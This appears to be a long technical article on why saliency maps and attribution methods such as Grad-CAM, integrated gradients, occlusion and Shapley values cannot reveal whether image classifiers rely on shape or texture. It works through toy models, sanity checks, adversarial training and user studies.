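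They also measured how well the maps overlapped with hand-drawn object masks. For this ResNet-34, the average overlap was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. Researchers have often used such overlap to judge attribution methods, and Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM partly on how well it located objects. Draelos and Carin argue that this test assumes the classifier uses the whole object, which is what the map is supposed to check. If a classifier recognises trains by the tracks, an accurate map highlights the tracks and scores badly. Choosing methods by their overlap with objects therefore favours methods that highlight whole objects, regardless of what the classifier uses.

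### Gradients that draw outlines

Gradient methods score individual pixels, so they avoid the coarse grid. The simplest is the plain gradient, the pixel-sensitivity map of Simonyan and colleagues. These maps are often speckled, and several later methods aim to reduce the speckle.

- Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and multiplies the total by the difference between the two.
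- Guided backpropagation changes the calculation itself. On the way back through the network, it sets every negative gradient to zero at each ReLU, the function that replaces negative activations with zero.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

These maps often have crisp contours. The contours can appear even if the network doesn't use shape, though they look like evidence that it does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) explains why with a very small network that applies one filter to the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest.

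A row of ten pixels from the middle of a picture can show the effect, with a dark sofa in the left half and a bright cat in the right. For each pixel, the filter adds the pixel's brightness to its left neighbour's and subtracts its right neighbour's.

```
Brightness          1  1  1  1  1  3  3  3  3  3
Gradient            1  1  1  0  0  2  1  1  1  1
Gradient × input    1  1  1  0  0  6  3  3  3  3
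```

In the flat areas the filter's result is positive everywhere, and each pixel has a gradient of 1. At the fifth pixel the result is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, which the network sets to zero. Small changes no longer affect that result, so the gradients of the three pixels around it change. The edge therefore stands out in the gradient row, even though nobody trained the filter. But the shape of the cat's outline cannot influence the network's answer, because the network adds up local results regardless of where they are.

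A gradient depends on which units are active nearby. The pattern of active units stays the same throughout a uniform area and changes at its border. A fur detector becomes active where the fur begins, so the gradient map of a classifier that relies on fur may well trace the cat's border. Adebayo and colleagues prove this kind of edge effect only for their single-layer network and suggest that deeper networks may behave similarly.

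In the third row of the example, multiplying by the input copies the photograph into the map, so the bright cat now appears as a filled area. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient, and the map looks like the digit. When Adebayo and colleagues kept an image fixed and replaced the gradient with random numbers, the structure of the image still dominated the product. LRP can have the same problem, since its common ε version is equivalent to gradient times input for networks that use only ReLUs and no added constants.

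Guided backpropagation draws the sharpest contours of these methods, but its maps depend little on the class. Selvaraju and colleagues show that its maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph are almost identical. A theoretical study that Adebayo and colleagues cite found that the method partly reconstructs the input image.

### The randomisation tests and the objection to them

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on the network. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image. For Inception v3, an ImageNet network, they did this in 17 stages and drew a new map at each. For the second test, they shuffled all the labels in MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing pictures, then trained networks on them. These networks memorized more than 95% of their training images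 but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method explains what a network has learned, its maps for the altered networks in both tests should differ clearly from its maps for normally trained ones.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation's map hardly changed, and neither did that of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM to bring out the stripes and pointed ears of the tiger cat, but much of the method's fine detail comes from a map that looks nearly the same for a network with random weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes both guided methods as "essentially edge detectors". An edge detector is a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using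 a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird in the test photograph remained recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many of the model's layers. When they ignored plus and minus signs, the ranking of pixels by importance also stayed similar to the original, but when they included the signs, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

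Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images confounded these tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit, and an ImageNet photograph often has one centred object. A random network may respond to that object, and a correct map of the trained network should highlight it too, so the two networks' maps can look similar even if the method works correctly.

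They therefore designed tasks with a known right answer that differs from the most obvious object. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they put a digit and a rectangle or circle in the same picture, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In a third, they placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, made the label depend only on the espresso, and trained a ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object, and the maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

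This is a good reason not to reject guided backpropagation outright. Yona and Greenfeld show only a few maps and judge them by eye, but a method that ignored the network could not have picked out the espresso. They agree that nobody should explain a model with a method that ignores it, but they think the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new type of image classifier.

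The objection does little to reassure someone reading the map of an ordinary cat photograph. The photograph has one prominent object, so Yona and Greenfeld would expect trained and random networks to produce similar maps for it. Their own tasks also test only whether a map finds the right object. A map that correctly marks the espresso doesn't show whether the network used the rim of the cup or the colour of the coffee.

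### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion methods cover part of the image and record how the class score changes, so they need no access to the inside of the network. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, traces the approach to a 2013 method that slides a rectangle across the image. If the score drops when the rectangle covers a cat's head, the head must matter.

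On the cat grid from the previous section, each of the 12 fur cells added 3 to a total that the classifier divided by 36. Suppose the classifier scores a grey square as 0. Covering one fur cell with grey then lowers the logit from 1 to about 0.92, and covering a piece of sofa changes nothing. The occlusion map has the same value on every fur cell and zero elsewhere, so it again has the shape of a cat.

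Covering a region of an image removes all its cues at once. A grey square over an ear, for example, hides the pointed contour, the fur and the colour. A classifier's score would drop if it relied on any one of these, so we can't tell from the size of the drop which one it used.

Covering only the middle of the cat leaves its outline intact, so small squares can in principle separate surface from outline. But in their comparison of methods, Englebert and colleagues used squares of 64 by 64 pixels, moved 8 pixels at a time over an image of 224 by 224. If the map gives each pixel the average drop over all the squares that cover it, then in a square object 128 pixels wide, only the very centre is far enough from the border for all those squares to stay inside the object. Every other pixel gets a value that mixes surface with outline.

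The grey square also adds sharp edges and a flat surface that no cat has, so the score may drop because the image has become strange. Englebert and colleagues raise this problem for a related test of saliency maps, which deletes pixels in order of importance. They prefer to replace the pixels with a blurred copy of the photograph, because a uniform colour can create artificial edges. Blurring is also biased for the question here, because it removes fine texture but keeps much of the colour and coarse shape.

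Random masking, as in the method called RISE, covers many places at once. Sakowicz describes the steps. The program makes a small grid and switches each cell on with probability p and off otherwise. It enlarges the grid into a soft-edged mask, shifts it by a random amount, multiplies the photograph by it and records the score of the class. After N masks, the value at each location x is

map(x) = (1/(N × p)) × (sum of score(n) × mask(n, x) over all masks n)

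so a location gets a high value if the class scored well when that location was visible. Every mask darkens contour, fur and colour by the same factor. Sakowicz reports that large covers give accurate but coarse maps, while small ones give noisy maps unless the program uses more than about 10,000 masks. Small covers also make it less likely that one mask captures a whole feature.

LIME, a widely used method for explaining all kinds of classifiers, first uses a separate algorithm to divide the photograph into superpixels, which are irregular segments of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It then hides random combinations of superpixels, records the classifier's scores and fits a simple linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible. Each superpixel's importance is its weight in that model.

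Segments usually follow object borders because colour and texture change there. If the cat's flank is one segment and the classifier uses only a small patch of fur in the middle, LIME highlights the whole flank, up to the cat's outline. The segmentation algorithm produces that outline without using the classifier. LIME can still show that a classifier relies on the sofa, but a close match between the highlighted area and the cat is almost no evidence that the classifier uses shape.

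Researchers have sometimes used occlusion to check other methods. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps on 2,510 images and found an average rank correlation of 0.254, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of locations. The agreement is modest, and even perfect agreement would concern only location, since Grad-CAM and occlusion both merge the cues within a region. Shapley values, which divide a score fairly among parts of an image, have the same limit.

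### From numbers to a coloured overlay

Software usually rescales each saliency map separately to the range from 0 to 1 before displaying it. The strongest cell becomes 1 and appears bright red, however weak its evidence was. On the cat grid, a map with 3 on every fur cell would look identical to one with 0.03 on every fur cell, although the first logit is 100 times the second.

Rescaling can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose a map has values of 2.2 on the cat and 2.0 on the sofa. If the software sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, the cat turns red and the sofa blue, and the classifier appears to have ignored the sofa. If it only divides by the highest value, the sofa gets a value of 0.91 and the two look nearly the same.

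Many displays also drop the signs of the attribution values. Adebayo and colleagues show maps with and without signs for gradient times input and integrated gradients. When they randomised the model's weights, the signs changed, but the maps without signs still showed the bird. These results suggest that displaying absolute values hides the part of the map that responds most clearly to the loss of the trained weights. Rescaling also means that the values from integrated gradients no longer add up to the model's output.

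SmoothGrad often makes speckled maps clearer by averaging the maps of many copies of the photograph, each with random noise added. Averaging suppresses dots that appear in only a few of the maps. Englebert and colleagues used 50 copies. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that when the network's weights are made random, the SmoothGrad map becomes a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. The contours in a smoothed map can therefore still come from the photograph itself.

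Finally, the software lays the colours, usually half transparent, over the photograph. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that users nearly always see this enlarged overlay and hardly ever the coarse grid behind it. For a ResNet-50, the grid is 49 squares, which don't show ears, legs or a tail. In the overlay, the photograph supplies these at full resolution, and the red patch seems to follow them.

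## Why models that use different cues can produce the same map

The problems so far come from the attribution methods, which use coarse grids, average gradients and copy edges from the photograph. But even a method without these faults could give the same map for a model that relies on texture and one that relies on shape. Two very small models, applied to the cat grid from earlier, show how.

### Two models of one cat

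On that grid, 12 of the 36 cells show fur and the rest show sofa. The fur counter counts the cells that show fur, wherever they are, and divides by 12. The arrangement model ignores fur. It gives a score of 1 if all 12 positions of the cat layout show something other than sofa, and 0 otherwise. Both models score the photograph 1.

To make an occlusion map, we turn one cell at a time into sofa and record how far the score falls. Covering a fur cell lowers the fur counter's score by 1/12, from 12/12 to 11/12, and the arrangement model's score by 1, from 1 to 0. Covering a sofa cell changes neither score. Each map therefore has a single value across all the fur cells and zero elsewhere, and the two maps become identical once the software divides each by its highest value.

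Rescaling is not the only reason for the match. Shapley values, which come from game theory, give both models the same map without it. Start with a picture of an empty sofa and uncover the cells of the photograph one by one in random order. A cell's Shapley value is the amount by which the score rises when that cell appears, averaged over all possible orders:

φ(i) = sum over all sets T without i of [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T and i) − v(T) ]

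Here n is the number of cells, |T| is the number of cells in the set T, and v(T) is the score when only the cells in T are visible. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the cells in T come before cell i.

In the fur counter, each fur cell raises the score by 1/12 whenever it appears, so its Shapley value is 1/12. In the arrangement model, the score stays at 0 until the last of the 12 cat cells appears and then jumps to 1. Each cat cell comes last among the 12 in 1/12 of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is also 1/12. The sofa cells get zero in both models.

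This happens because Shapley values add up to the total change in the score, and cells with interchangeable roles get equal shares. Any model that treats the 12 cat cells alike, and outputs 1 for the whole cat and 0 for the empty sofa, has the same map. A model that needs any six of the 12 cells is another example.

Integrated gradients also produce the same map for both models. Let each of the 12 cat cells have an activation that runs from 0 for sofa to 1 for the original cell. The average of the activations is a smooth version of the fur counter, and their product is a smooth version of the arrangement model, because a single zero makes the product zero. Along the path from the empty sofa to the photograph, all 12 activations have the same value t. For each cell, the gradient of the average is always 1/12 and the gradient of the product is t¹¹. Both integrate to 1/12 from t = 0 to t = 1,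 which is the cell's attribution.

We can tell the two models apart by changing the cues. If we shuffle the cells, the fur counter still finds 12 fur cells and scores 1, but the arrangement model scores 0. If we replace the fur with elephant skin and keep the layout, the fur counter scores 0 and the arrangement model scores 1.

### What the unscaled numbers add

The two models behave differently when we remove more than one cell at a time, so masking can reveal a difference that the finished map doesn't show. Turning two cat cells into sofa lowers the fur counter's score by 2/12 and the arrangement model's by 1. The interaction score is the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops, the comparison behind Brendel and Bethge's masking test. It is 0 for the fur counter and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the arrangement model. The models also differ in their unscaled occlusion maps, where the 12 separate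 drops add up to 1 for the fur counter, which is its whole score, but to 12 for the arrangement model.

Deletion curves also use more than one removal. A deletion curve shows how the score falls as we remove cells in order of their saliency, starting with the highest. An insertion curve starts from the empty sofa and adds the cells in the same order. Researchers usually report the area under each curve, which is its average height, and compare it with the area for a random order. A good map should have a lower deletion area and a higher insertion area than the random order. For the two models and all 36 cells, the areas are:

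| Model | Deletion, map order | Deletion, random order | Insertion, map order | Insertion, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur counter | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Arrangement model | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07 |

The areas differ although the rescaled maps are the same. They show whether a model adds up evidence from separate cells or needs the cells together, not whether it uses texture. Two more models illustrate this. The stencil is an additive shape model that scores the share of the 12 cat positions containing something other than sofa. The strict fur model is an all-or-nothing texture model that scores 1 if at least 12 cells anywhere show fur, and 0 otherwise.

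| Change to the photograph | Fur counter | Stencil | Strict fur model | Arrangement model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One cat cell becomes sofa | 11/12 | 11/12 | 0 | 0 |
| Two cat cells become sofa | 10/12 | 10/12 | 0 | 0 |
| Cells shuffled | 1 | 3/12 | 1 | 0 |
| Fur becomes elephant skin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The stencil scores 3/12 on the shuffled picture from earlier because three fur cells happen to land on cat positions. Under masking, the stencil and the fur counter give the same score for each of the 4,096 ways to choose which of the 12 cat cells to hide. Their occlusion maps, Shapley values, deletion curves and interaction scores therefore match exactly, with or without rescaling. The strict fur model and the arrangement model match each other in the same way.

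Additivity is some evidence that a network doesn't rely on shape, because a network that needs an object's parts in a certain arrangement will probably show interactions between distant parts. But a texture model can show such interactions too, for example if its fur detector needs a minimum amount of fur, or if the researcher measures the probability after softmax, which is not additive even when the logit is.

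The maps also depend on what fills the covered cells. If we cover a cat cell with grey instead of sofa, the fur counter's score still falls by 1/12, but the arrangement model's score doesn't change, because a grey cell still differs from the sofa. Grey masks therefore distinguish the two models, since they change the texture and keep the layout. The distinction is less clear in real photographs, because a grey square on the edge of a cat hides part of its contour.

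### A network trained on 3D shape

Something similar happened with a real network. In *From Images to 3D Shape Attributes*, Fouhey, Gupta and Zisserman (2016) trained a convolutional network on photographs of sculptures to predict 12 shape properties, such as whether a sculpture has flat surfaces, holes or thin parts. The dataset has 143,000 photographs of works by 242 artists, and no artist's work appears in both the training and the test images.

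Fouhey and colleagues drew class activation maps for each property and compared them with hand-drawn outlines of the sculptures in 40 images. For each of the 12 properties, the maps gave a random sculpture pixel a higher value than a random background pixel at least 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Averaging the 12 maps raised this to 85%. They concluded that the sculpture drives the predictions, whichever part of it the network uses.

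To find out which cues the network used, they rendered grey objects that change gradually from a sphere to a cube and pasted them onto ten background photographs. They combined the outline of one object with the shading of another, for example a cube's outline with a ball's shading. The network's score for flat surfaces varied by 0.71 to 0.73 when only the shading changed from sphere to cube, and by 0.14 to 0.15 when only the outline changed. Adjusting the contrast of a random noise pattern on the surface until it looked like marble also changed the predictions, presumably because most marble statues have few flat surfaces. Still, the predictions followed the true shape closely for each of the six surfaces they tried.

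The network therefore relied mostly on shading, less on the outline and a little on texture, but the maps show none of this. Some maps did suggest more specific reasons. For ground contact, they highlighted the place where a sculpture's legs split apart, and for roughness, they highlighted rough surfaces. The comparison is imperfect because Fouhey and colleagues had to replace the network's last layers and retrain it to draw the maps. The two versions gave similar outputs, with a correlation of 0.87.

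### Reading the cue from the spread of a map

Researchers have also tried to infer the cue from the size of the highlighted area, but they have interpreted size in opposite ways. Mishra and colleagues linked wide Grad-CAM maps to shape and narrow ones to texture, while Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *BarkNet-Lite*, took evidence spread widely over a tree trunk as a sign of a texture classifier.

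Mishra and colleagues based their reading on a visual comparison of saliency maps. Their main figure shows photographs that their texture-suppressed network classified correctly and the ordinary ImageNet network got wrong. In one, the ordinary network's map covers only a bird's body, while the texture-suppressed network's map covers the whole bird. These photographs are a biased sample for comparing how much of the object each map covers, because a network that misclassifies a photograph may have missed part of the evidence, whichever cue it uses. The cases where only the ordinary network was right are in a supplement.

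The same paper has better evidence for its conclusion. On Sketch-ImageNet, a set of drawings with little or no texture, its network classified 24.5% of images correctly, compared with 13.0% for the ordinary network. This test removes the texture cue, so it bears directly on whether the network needs it.

The training recipe alone would not have shown whether the network relied on shape or texture, because it ended with further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues had raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% by training it on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings. But *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that further training on ordinary ImageNet returned such a network to a texture bias of 79.7%.

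Ali and colleagues built a small network that identifies 20 tree species in Bangladesh from photographs of their bark. It reached 96.6% accuracy on average over five training runs. This is probably too optimistic for new trees, because photographs of the same trunk appear in both the training and the test images, as they point out. They checked its Grad-CAM maps on 200 test images with deletion and insertion curves:

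| Order of removal or insertion | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.342 | 0.354 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.298 | 0.476 |

Ali and colleagues call the difference from random order "modest" and say this is expected of a texture classifier whose evidence spreads across the trunk. If the evidence were spread evenly over the whole picture, every order would indeed be equally good. If a texture fills a share q of the picture and the score is additive, both gaps from random order are (1 − q)/2, so they are only 0.05 for a trunk that fills 90% of the frame.

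A small gap can also have other causes. In the toy example, the arrangement model has a much smaller deletion gap than the fur counter (about 0.05 against 0.33) because removing almost any cells destroys the arrangement. A poor map would also produce a small gap, and so would a classifier that relies on colour, which covers a trunk as evenly as its texture does. The bark gaps also differ, at 0.044 for deletion and 0.122 for insertion. An additive model would have equal gaps if both tests used the same filling, so the simple account of evenly spread texture does not quite fit.

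The network quite likely does use texture. The photographs were taken 20 to 60 centimetres from the trunk, so they show little of the tree's overall shape, and species differ in the cracks and scars of their bark. But this argument is based on the task, not the maps. None of the six experiments removes a cue from the test photographs, for example by smoothing the bark or turning the pictures grey. In the closest one, Ali and colleagues removed the network's first texture stage and its separate colour pathway, then retrained the network. Accuracy hardly changed (96.56%), but the retrained network still received colour photographs.

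Ali and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned to recognise the places where they took the photographs. Their maps are more useful for this question, and the maps mostly highlight the trunk rather than leaves or sky.

The spread of a map can also change for reasons unrelated to the type of cue. Suppose 11 fur cells contribute 3 points each and one ear cell contributes 30. After rescaling, the ear is bright red and the fur cells have a value of 0.1, so the map looks narrow even though the fur supplies 33 of the 63 points. The classifier that used only the rings on a cat's tail also had a narrow map, although rings are a texture. A larger cat gives a wider map under almost any cue.

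To justify either reading, researchers would have to measure the spread of saliency in models whose cues they already know. They could train some networks to rely on texture and others on shape, confirm this by removing each cue, and compute a fixed measure of spread, such as the share of the object with saliency values above half the maximum. The comparison should use the same randomly chosen photographs for every network, including photographs that all the networks classify correctly. If spread predicted the cue in new networks, a reader could use it as evidence of the cue. Neither paper reports such a test.

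### Adversarial training and cleaner maps

Adversarial training provides the best case for inferring from a saliency map that a model relies on shape. An adversarial example is an image with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. In adversarial training, the training program searches for the most harmful change to each image within a fixed limit, called the budget, and trains the network on the changed images.

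In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) used SmoothGrad maps to compare adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The adversarially trained networks' maps were much sparser, with most of the high values on the contours of objects, while the ordinary networks' maps were noisier. The difference remained when Zhang and Zhu changed the images' textures with style transfer or pushed the pixel values towards black and white.

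Zhang and Zhu then tested whether the adversarially trained networks used shape more than the ordinary network did, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of maps alone. They applied style transfer to the test images of two datasets. For each network, they took the images it had classified correctly before the transfer and measured the share it still classified correctly afterward. On Caltech-256, this share was 16.8% for the ordinary network and between 19.8% and 22.5% for the nine adversarially trained networks. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 7.3% for the ordinary network and between 15.1% and 21.1% for the others. Because adversarial training lowers accuracy on normal images, they also tested a deliberately undertrained ordinary network. Its shares were only 9.8% and 7.2%, respectively, so lower accuracy does not explain the improvement.

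So the contour-like maps and the reduced dependence on texture appeared together. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* also found that adversarially trained networks have a stronger shape bias than ordinary ones. But the effect was limited in Zhang and Zhu's test, where even the best network lost more than three quarters of its correct answers when the texture changed.

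Adversarial training may also make maps sparse for a reason that has nothing to do with shape. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace the sparsity to the way the training limits the network's gradients. The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the largest possible drop in the score is

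ε × (|w1| + |w2| + ... )

where w1, w2 and so on are the weights. Training against this attacker favours a small sum of absolute weights, and that usually means relying on few pixels.

Suppose two classes differ by 2 in pixel A and by 1 in pixel B, and the classifier needs a score difference of 2. It can use A alone with a weight of 1, or both pixels with weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The absolute weights add up to 1 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so the attacker can do less damage to the classifier that uses A alone. That classifier's gradient map has one bright pixel. A penalty on the squares of the weights would instead favour 0.8 and 0.4, whose squares add up to 0.8 rather than 1.

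Both pixels could lie in a patch of fur, and the result would be the same. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with two layers of weights, as the amount of data and the number of units grow and the budget shrinks to zero. Their training problem is strictly equivalent to adversarial training only for certain loss functions, and the networks in Zhang and Zhu's experiments are much deeper. The proof doesn't rule out that those networks use shape, but it makes a sparse gradient map weak evidence of shape use on its own, since the training penalty can produce one in other ways.

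Maps also vary with the size of the perturbation budget. In medical images, *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) found that gradient maps matched the lesion better as the budget rose from 0.5 to 4, but began to get noisier at a budget of 9. These changes may only be in how the gradients look, so they don't show that the network's use of shape rose and then fell.

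Other comparisons report similar improvements. *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018) shows gradient maps from two adversarially trained networks for a photograph of a car with text in the background. One network has large gradients on the text, and the other has much smaller ones there. This difference shows how the networks respond to the background, but not which cue on the car either network used. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness, cautions that claims about robust networks being closer to human vision rest mostly on visualisations.

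The spread of a saliency map is also hard to interpret. Zhang and Zhu associate reliance on shape with sparse maps, while Mishra and colleagues associate it with wide ones. Both can be true, because a pixel-level gradient map can be sparse along an object's contours while a coarse Grad-CAM map covers the whole object. A rule that links spread to shape would therefore have to state which attribution method it applies to.

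### Masks that belong to no single classifier

*Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) describes a way to make saliency maps that don't depend on one classifier. It starts with an example in which every image consists of two identical copies of a picture side by side. One classifier uses only the left copy and another uses only the right. They are equally accurate, but their maps highlight opposite halves of the image. If both classifiers rely on fur, they use the same cue and still produce different maps. Two classifiers' maps can therefore match or differ without proving whether the classifiers use the same cues.

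Żołna and colleagues wanted a map of everything that any classifier could use. They trained a second network to produce a mask for each image, and trained it together with the classifier in alternating steps:

1. The classifier learns to recognise both the original images and the images with the masked parts removed.
2. The program picks either the current classifier or an earlier version of it.
3. The mask network learns to hide the parts that make this classifier uncertain, with a penalty for hiding too much.

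If the classifier recognises cats by their ears, the mask network learns to hide the ears. The classifier then learns to use the tail, so the mask has to cover the tail too. Eventually, the mask should cover all the useful evidence. Żołna and colleagues set the penalty so that the masks covered about half of each image on average.

The box around the masked area failed to match the object's true location 36.1% of the time, compared with 53.5% for a mask network trained against one fixed classifier and 34.3% for one trained with the objects' locations. The masks also worked on 37 classifiers other than the one used in training, 20 of them newly trained ResNet-50s. After software filled the hidden areas from their surroundings, these classifiers recognised many of the images masked by the fixed-classifier network, but did much worse on those masked by the network with the 36.1% error.

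A mask of this kind covers fur, outline and colour together, because each is a cue that some classifier could use. The mask network also finds objects from classes that were not in its training set. When Żołna and colleagues trained the system on 800 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, its localisation error was 37.4% to 38.0% on groups of those classes and 37.9% to 40.0% on groups of the remaining ones. The mask network can mark the outline of an unfamiliar animal well, but its map gives little information about which cues a particular classifier would use to recognise that animal.

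## Whether people and similarity scores can detect such reliance from maps

The fur counter and the arrangement model give the same map of a cat, so nobody could tell them apart from that map. Real networks are messier, and people usually look at many maps, so they might still work out which cue a network relies on. Researchers have tested what people learn from saliency maps, and they have also trained networks to use a chosen cue and checked whether the maps reveal it.

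### What people learned about a cat and horse detector

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict the outputs of a VGG-16. They had trained the network on photographs with 20 classes, where one photograph can contain several objects. They did not try to maximize its accuracy, because they wanted participants to learn about its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

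Each participant saw 14 new photographs, seven for "cat" and seven for "horse", and predicted for each one whether the network would detect the animal. Each photograph appeared next to 12 similar training images. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of them, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map for each of these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they had to judge. The maps came from LRP, which passes the class score back through the network to the pixels. Independently of whether they saw maps, half of the participants saw the network's ten highest class scores for each example.

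People who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who did not (p = 0.045). The class scores made no significant difference, and neither scores nor maps changed how confident people felt. The improvement from maps is small, and 60.7% is low for this set of photographs. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14, counting false detections, so always answering "yes" would have been right 71% of the time. Participants did not know this, and they tended to assume that the network would be right. They predicted a correct answer in 67.3% of cases, while the network was correct in 42.9%.

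Across all groups, participants predicted only 46.9% of the false detections and 36.7% of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives different figures, 49.2% and 43.8%, but all four are below half. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from these subsets because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks.

They also asked participants which features the network was sensitive to. Two of the researchers then separated features that a map could mark at a particular place, such as ears, legs, a saddle or the animal's outline, from general properties of the picture, such as colour, background, blur and lighting. Features that a map could mark made up 83.9% of the answers from people who saw maps and 54.6% from people who did not. For horses, people with maps named legs, outline, tail and belly much more often, and people without maps named colour and background more often.

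The researchers counted fur, skin and patterns on the animal as features with a location, so someone who saw a map and answered "fur" raised the 83.9% as much as someone who answered "outline". The result shows that maps draw people's attention to features with a location, but not whether people came to believe that the model relies on shape or on texture.

We also don't know whether the people who named the outline were right, because nobody measured how much this network relied on outlines or fur. The attribution method may have encouraged them to name the outline. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose LRP over LIME partly because LRP highlights the contours of objects, which most people in their pilot studies preferred. As with other pixel-level methods, some of those contours may come from the photograph rather than the network.

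They also suggest that maps could lead people to neglect general properties such as colour and contrast, which have no single location. A map can highlight a coloured surface, but a person asked to name a feature will probably name the highlighted part of the object rather than its colour. *AttributionLab* (2023) makes the more general point that when a map highlights an object, people may conclude that the network uses the object as they would, although it may be using different features.

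### Planted tags, stripes and blur

To test whether people read a saliency map correctly, researchers need a network whose cue they already know. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such networks by planting shortcuts in the training images. The images were hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

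They planted three kinds of signal, each in the training images of a single class: a small text tag like one a hospital might print on an X-ray, a distinctive pattern of vertical stripes, and a background blur that left the hand, knee or dog sharp. In the hand X-rays, for example, every image in the pre-puberty group might have the tag, so a network could learn to predict "pre-puberty" whenever the tag was present.

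To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they calculated a spurious score. For a signal that goes with class j, it is

score = P(the network answers j after the signal is added), over images that lack the signal and that the network did not assign to j

If a network assigns 100 untagged X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes 90 of those answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues classed a network as relying on a signal if its score for that signal was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

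This score is closer to cue preference than to feature reliance. It measures how often the network follows the tag when the bones in the X-ray indicate a different class. A network with a score of 0.9 might still recognise many pre-puberty hands without the tag. This matters little for whether a map reveals the tag, because the tag clearly influences the answer on images that contain it.

They compared maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images window by window for brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1. They treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made three main comparisons:

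- **Known signal.** They compared the shortcut network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score means that the method finds a signal the user already knows about.
- **Cause for concern.** They compared the shortcut network's and a normal network's maps of an image without the signal. A high score means that the maps would not alert a user who has never seen the signal.
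- **False alarm.** They compared the two networks' maps of an image containing the signal. A high score means that a user could wrongly suspect the normal network.

In a variant of the false-alarm test, they compared the normal network's map with the ideal map. The table shows the result beside the known-signal scores for the tag and the blur.

| Images and method | Tag, network uses it | Tag, normal network | Blur, network uses it |
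|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Hands, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Hands, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Hands, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Dogs, plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

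The maps of networks that used the tag or the stripes resembled the ideal map fairly well, but for the blur the resemblance was weak in every case. Another table in the paper's appendix lists much higher scores for the blur in hand X-rays, from 0.49 to 0.92. The paper's conclusions match the lower figures.

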